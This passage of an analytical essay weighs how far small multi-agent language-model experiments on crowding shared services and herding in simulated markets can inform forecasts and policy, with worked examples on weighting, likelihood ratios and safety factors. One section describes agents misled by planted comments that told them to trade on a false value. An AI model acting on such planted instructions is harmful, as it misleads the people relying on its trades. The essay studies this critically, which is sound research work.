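The petrol study shows why this works better than carrying over an average. Germany's overall figure of 9% or 15% depends on how many German stations had rivals with the software. The separate effects are easier to apply to other countries. Suppose that in another country, both stations have adopted the software in a tenth of two-station areas. The formula predicts that margins across all two-station areas will be 0.1 × 38% = 3.8% higher on average, or 19% higher if both stations have adopted it in half of these areas.

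But some conditions never varied in Germany. Every station there must report price changes to the authorities in real time, and the prices are public, so an algorithm can detect a rival's price cut at once. Applying the formula to a country without such a rule requires knowing the effect of adoption when prices are harder to observe, and German data can't show that, however many stations they include. The German result is a better guide to France and Spain, which also have price-disclosure policies.

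Weighting can also go wrong when every cell has data. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers record language skill instead of age. If skill only reflects age, and New Yorkers acquire it younger, then people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently. For agents, the model's name could be similarly misleading. Weighting results for Claude and GPT by market share would be a mistake if behavior depended on the scaffold rather than the model, and each model usually ran in a different one.

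Another error is to treat a consequence of the agents' behaviour as a fixed background condition. Whether a service has a rate limiter is a background condition, but the share of requests it refuses depends partly on what the agents do, so changing the agents also changes the weights. A forecaster who used last month's refusal rate to predict the effect of a new model would leave out part of that effect.

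### One claim from the agent games

Johnson's claim about crowding is precise enough to evaluate with the formula. In a 15-agent version of the game, adding the code that sorts learning agents with similar dispositions into tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents is what matters, and an operator can know this ratio before deployment.

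Suppose for simplicity that every service in the target has one of these two ratios, and let w be the share with the tighter one. The average effect of adding the code is

$$-11.9\,w+8.9\,(1-w).$$

On average, the code raises the overload rate by 4.7 points if 20% of the services are tight and lowers it by 5.7 points if 70% are. The average effect changes sign when about 43% are tight, so its direction depends on a share that nobody has measured. An operator with a single service can look up the effect at the right ratio without knowing that share.

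Johnson reasonably defends using only seven or 15 tiny models by pointing to the intended targets, which are small groups of devices, such as monitors on a hospital ward or cars at a junction, that run small models without a reliable internet connection. The number and size of the models may be about right for those groups, but the result is much less relevant to thousands of cloud agents running frontier models.

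Rate limiting is a problem for both targets because Johnson's game has no limiter to reject requests and no software to retry them.

| Room for | Effect of tribes without a limiter | Effect of tribes with a limiter and retries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of agents | −11.9 points | Never tested |
| 67% of agents | +8.9 points | Never tested |

Suppose that 90% of the target services have a rate limiter and half of all services are tight. The measured cells then carry only a tenth of the weight and contribute −0.15 points to the average. The effect in the empty cells could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the overall effect lies between about −90 and +90. A forecaster can narrow this range only by assuming something about limiters, for example that they make no difference. The assumption of no difference is hard to defend, because refused requests that are retried add to demand in the following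 rounds, and the tribes affect how much demand varies from round to round.

Other agent experiments don't isolate the limiter's effect. Mori's and Johnson's experiments also had no limiter. Ezaki and colleagues used one in every run of their two-server task, so they had no runs without it for comparison. Comparing their results with Johnson's wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the two experiments also differ in the models, the task and the number of rounds.

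Ezaki and colleagues give a reason not to assume that an untested condition makes no difference. When both servers worked throughout, GPT-6 Luna agents' jobs finished later if the agents were shown how many requests each server had received. When a server failed and then recovered, showing these counts to Claude Haiku 5.5 agents cut the share of missed deadlines from 74.0% to 19.8%, because the counts revealed that the server was working again. Anyone who had tested only the version without a failure would have advised operators to hide the counts. The two versions also used different models, so the failure may not explain the whole reversal.

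Filling the empty cells in Johnson's game would take little computing time or coding. A full set of runs with seven agents took about 90 minutes on a single graphics processor, and adding a limiter and a retry rule would take a few lines of code. The new results would be useful only to the extent that the added limiter and retry rule resemble those that real services and scaffolds use.

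## How much weight should forecasts and policy give these experiments?

Expert and government reports on AI risk have so far warned about crowding agents more cautiously than some experimenters do in their abstracts. But the reports have little direct evidence to draw on, and the experimenters give conflicting advice. Policymakers therefore need a way to decide how much a result from a small game should change a forecast or a rule.

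### What the risk reports cite

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) survey how groups of agents can fail. One of their examples of crowding is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. They also warn that agents could deplete or block shared resources such as communication networks and web services.

Hammond and colleagues wrote a year before Mori and Johnson's bar experiment. They cite experimental evidence from GovSim, a text game in which models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues conclude that such systems "may therefore replicate or even accelerate" the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking too much.

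The evidence supports only tentative claims. Overfishing reduces later fish stocks, whereas a server usually regains its capacity when requests stop, so forecasters can't use GovSim's collapse rate to estimate how often a website would fail. Hammond and colleagues don't use it that way. They ask for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, and suggest fine-tuning small models to stand in for agents that are too expensive to simulate in large numbers.

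*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports how several authorities describe multi-agent risks. The US standards agency NIST treats multi-agent threats as a separate area of risk. Guidance from a group of cybersecurity agencies stresses cascading failures, and a research report from China's standards committee TC260 lists "resource overload" as a threat. As the Consensus describes them, these documents name types of risk but don't estimate their likelihood. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to manage multi-agent systems.

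### Simulated markets

Financial authorities worry about herding, in which many traders buy or sell together. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has a project on this called Project Logos. According to BIS's *Observing the behaviour of LLM-based agents in a simulated financial market environment*, the project aims to observe language-model agents in market-like settings, compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, examine whether they amplify shocks, and test ways to change their behaviour.

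The comparison with rule-based agents could be especially useful, because if simple coded traders amplify a shock as much as language models do, the language models aren't the cause of the amplification. The project summary lists planned outputs but no findings, so for now it is evidence that central banks are interested in the question, but not evidence that agents herd.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, do have results. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They removed the part of each order that the gap between the asset's price and its fair value could explain, then compared what was left. If these remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the variance of the average across N models is

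$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho\right].$$

This is the earlier formula for the variance of total demand, divided by N². Adding models shrinks the part divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain no matter how many models traded.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, and the reported p-value of 0.001 appears to treat the pairs as independent. The remainders also include the models' responses to recent price trends and analysts' views, which varied across scenarios, so the correlation may be stronger among more capable models because they interpreted this information in the same sensible way.

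Other evidence also points to strong correlation between models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of trading agents, cites a prediction market in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.68 under the design-effect formula.

Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset, in which copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. For all three models tested, prices followed fair value more closely as the model's share of the traders rose.

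The benefit disappeared when every agent read eight comments a round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. An agent that believes this treats a displayed value of 120 as about 92 to 96, so it sells at 100 when it should buy. In markets with no noise traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

Since the comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, the agents were partly following instructions, as Mori and Johnson's optimists were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction least often (42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini). That fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of a tendency to follow instructions. Each market contained only one kind of language model,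 so the experiment didn't test whether the correlation between different capable models is harmful.

Other evidence on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analyst ratings from their prompts. None of the studies it reviews applied a market-wide measure of herding to live trading by agents.

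### An abstract and its caveats

Mori and Johnson state in their abstract that more capable agents "actually increase the rate of systemic failure". In the body of the paper, they call the comparison "not fully controlled" and ask for matched experiments to check it. Someone who reads only the abstract will see a causal claim that the experiment can't support.

The next paper omits the caveat. In it, Johnson, who co-wrote the bar study, cites that study's result to show that coordination failure isn't limited to small models, and describes the larger models as "worse, not better". A policymaker who treated the two papers as separate evidence for this claim would count one uncontrolled comparison twice.

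Groups of large models overloaded the resource more often than groups of small ones, but the groups also differed in other ways. Adding that second clause would have made the abstract more accurate. Ross and colleagues put their main caveat in their abstract, saying it is an open question whether the same dynamics arise outside financial markets.

### Early warning or false precision?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations but describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

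People who favour using the experiments can argue that no other evidence is available so early. Companies keep most records of deployed agents private, and failures can enter the public record only after they happen. The games cost little, and the pricing simulations suggest that even a very simplified model can reveal a mechanism that operates in real markets. On this view, it is better to waste some engineering time on a false warning than to miss a problem that could lead to an outage at a hospital.

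Critics can reply that a figure such as 72.5% looks like a measurement of the world but describes only a handful of games, and that rules based on it may address the wrong problem. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to "run identical cheap firmware". But this advice rests on the capacity-matching baseline, not on language models, and identical agents that could learn did worst when capacity was scarce. A city that installed the same learning model in every car could therefore be choosing the worst option, even though a booking system might have solved the problem.

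The experiments can also give false reassurance. Johnson's more sophisticated populations hardly ever overloaded a plentiful resource, and an operator might take that as a reason to skip load tests. The game has no retries or crashes, so its results can't justify that decision. Reid and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, in which an organisation justifies deployment with a test that misses a critical failure.

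Both sides have a point, and which should prevail depends largely on the proposed action. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to better logging, but a lot if it leads to a ban on the most useful models.

### Safety factors

In a report supported by the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying simulated failure rates by a safety factor. For example, with a simulated failure rate of 2% and a factor of 5, a planner would prepare for a rate of 10%. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a large one for a complex real-world system, but they don't specify values.

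A company could base the factor on how its past simulations compared with real use. Suppose it had simulated five earlier systems, and their failure rates in use were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 times the simulated rates. A factor of 4 would have been high enough for all five. No such record exists for the crowding games.

Multiplying a failure rate by a factor can push it above 100%, while a rate of zero stays at zero. For high rates, the planner can multiply the odds instead. A 60% chance has odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling them gives 3 to 1, or 75%. If no run fails, the planner can start from the highest rate that the data reasonably allow, which is about 14% after 20 runs. Reid and colleagues also recommend provoking rare failures, since repeating ordinary runs may never reveal them.

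Using a safety factor above 1 means assuming that the simulation understates the danger. That was true of Anthropic's background programs, which sent far more requests than any bar game would predict. But overload is already far more common in the bar games than it was at GitHub in August, and a safety factor would widen that gap. The multiplied rate is also a cautious planning figure, not a forecast of how often overload will occur.

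### Updating a forecast

A forecaster can ask how much likelier an experimental result is if the real risk exists than if it doesn't. This likelihood ratio converts the odds before the experiment into the odds after it:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result if the risk is real})}{P(\text{result if it is not})}.$$

The risk being forecast has to be specific, for example that within two years, independently run agents will repeatedly overload a major online service because they make similar decisions. If a forecaster gives this a 20% chance, the odds are 0.25. An experimental result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, or a 27% chance, while a ratio of 5 raises them to 1.25, or 56%.

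The table compares two hypothetical experiments that detect a real risk equally often but differ in how often they give a false alarm.

| | Weak experiment | Stronger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that agents overload the resource if the risk is real | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that they overload it if the risk is not real | 50% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio of an overload | 1.5 | 5 |
| Forecast after an overload, from a 20% prior | 27% | 56% |
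| Forecast after no overload, from a 20% prior | 11% | 7% |

The bar experiment probably belongs nearer the weak column. Its players could easily exceed the capacity-matching baseline even if deployed agents never caused trouble. Selfish players exceed that baseline, some personas encouraged players to go, and no rate limiter restricted them. The figure of 1.5 is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a forecaster who prefers 5 should be able to explain why a harmless population would so rarely produce the same result.

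Selective reporting lowers the ratio. Suppose researchers run the stronger experiment in four independent versions and publish only a version that produces overload. If the risk is real, at least one version will almost certainly produce it. If the risk isn't real, the chance that at least one does is still 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. The ratio falls from 5 to about 2.1, and the forecast rises only to 34%.

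Forecasters also can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios of similar studies. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 20% forecast to 36%. But if both studies use the same payoff rule and that rule causes the overload, the second study adds very little evidence.

To raise the ratio, researchers have to design experiments whose results would be less likely if the risk did not exist. More rounds of the same prompt reduce random error but leave any bias in the design. Researchers would raise the ratio more by varying the wording, including retries and a rate limiter, and running simple coded agents on the same task for comparison. Removing the suspected cause is another good test. When Ezaki and colleagues did this by giving each GPT-6.1 Sol agent a different random number, the group finished more jobs. The most convincing result would be a correct prediction,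 published in advance, about a real service that people would otherwise have expected to behave differently.

### Which decisions can rest on weak evidence?

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the overload in the forecast would cost a company $1 million, and each of two precautions would halve the loss. Logs and load tests cost $20,000, so they pay off if the probability of an overload is above 4%. Switching to weaker models costs $150,000 in lost work, so it pays off only if the probability is above 30%.

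At the prior of 20%, the company should already pay for logs and load tests, but it should not switch to weaker models. A weak experiment that raises the forecast to 27% changes neither decision, while a strong one that raises it to 56% would justify the switch. This calculation favors the switch because it assumes that weaker models would halve the loss, and the main evidence for that is Mori and Johnson's uncontrolled comparison.

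| Measure | Would it help if the games were wrong about agents? | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Log refusals, retries and agents' identities | Yes, logs help explain any overload | A plausible warning |
| Load-test with many agents starting at once | Yes, people and scripts also cause surges | A plausible warning |
| Randomise backoff and limit retries | Yes, failed requests can return together whatever sent them | Existing engineering evidence |
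| Require a mix of models | Probably not | Tests on real services in which mixing models reduces surges |
| Limit the capability of models | Probably not | Matched comparisons of several models, repeated on a real service |

Ross and colleagues propose another low-cost measure, regular audits of how correlated different models' actions are. Like logging, the audits would gather better evidence without restricting anyone.

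Rules about model diversity need stronger evidence because the sources disagree about what would help. Hammond and colleagues suggest that diversifying agents and their models might protect against correlated failures. Johnson recommends identical agents when capacity is scarce and diverse ones when it is plentiful. Ross and colleagues warn that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation, which they believe is capability.

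Limits on capability could also increase the load on a shared service, because a weaker model might need more attempts to finish the same task. This would count against Mori and Johnson's suggestion that smaller models may be safer for sharing a resource.

Their advice to make access random is better supported, but how well it works depends on the request probability. They suggest letting a language model set the overall policy while code makes the random choice for each request. In the earlier example of 100 independent agents and 60 places, matching the request probability to capacity, at 0.6, still overloads the service in about 46% of rounds. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces that to about 2% but leaves an average of ten places unused. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this trade-off between safety and waste. An operator also has to know roughly how many agents there are, which is rarely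 possible on a public service.

### A reporting standard

Mori and Johnson end with a useful list of improvements for future work, including margins of error, matched conditions, more baselines, varied prompts and exact model versions. A short standard for papers on crowding agents could add a few items to theirs:

1. Say whether the result is meant to show that a failure is possible, which direction a change pushes, how large an effect is, or when and where a failure will happen. Name the real system it is supposed to apply to, and put the main caveat in the abstract.
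2. Publish the complete prompts. Mori and Johnson's agents saw an "attendance threshold" of 0.5 as optional guidance. An agent that took this as its chance of going would exceed the baseline of one-third in the game with three players and one place.
3. Give the exact model versions, dates, settings and scaffold, including the rules for retries and timeouts.
4. Report the number of independent groups and a margin of error that treats each group as one observation.
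5. Compare the agents with capacity matching, with selfish players and with a simple program that learns from past rounds.
6. Report how large each overload was, how long it lasted and how much capacity went unused, as well as how often overload occurred.
7. List every wording, model and rule tried, including those that produced no overload.
8. Release the code and the logs of every round. Mori and Johnson offer their code on request, but public logs would let anyone check whether 72.5% is the share of rounds with an overload or without one.
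9. State a prediction about a real service or testbed, and what result would count against it.
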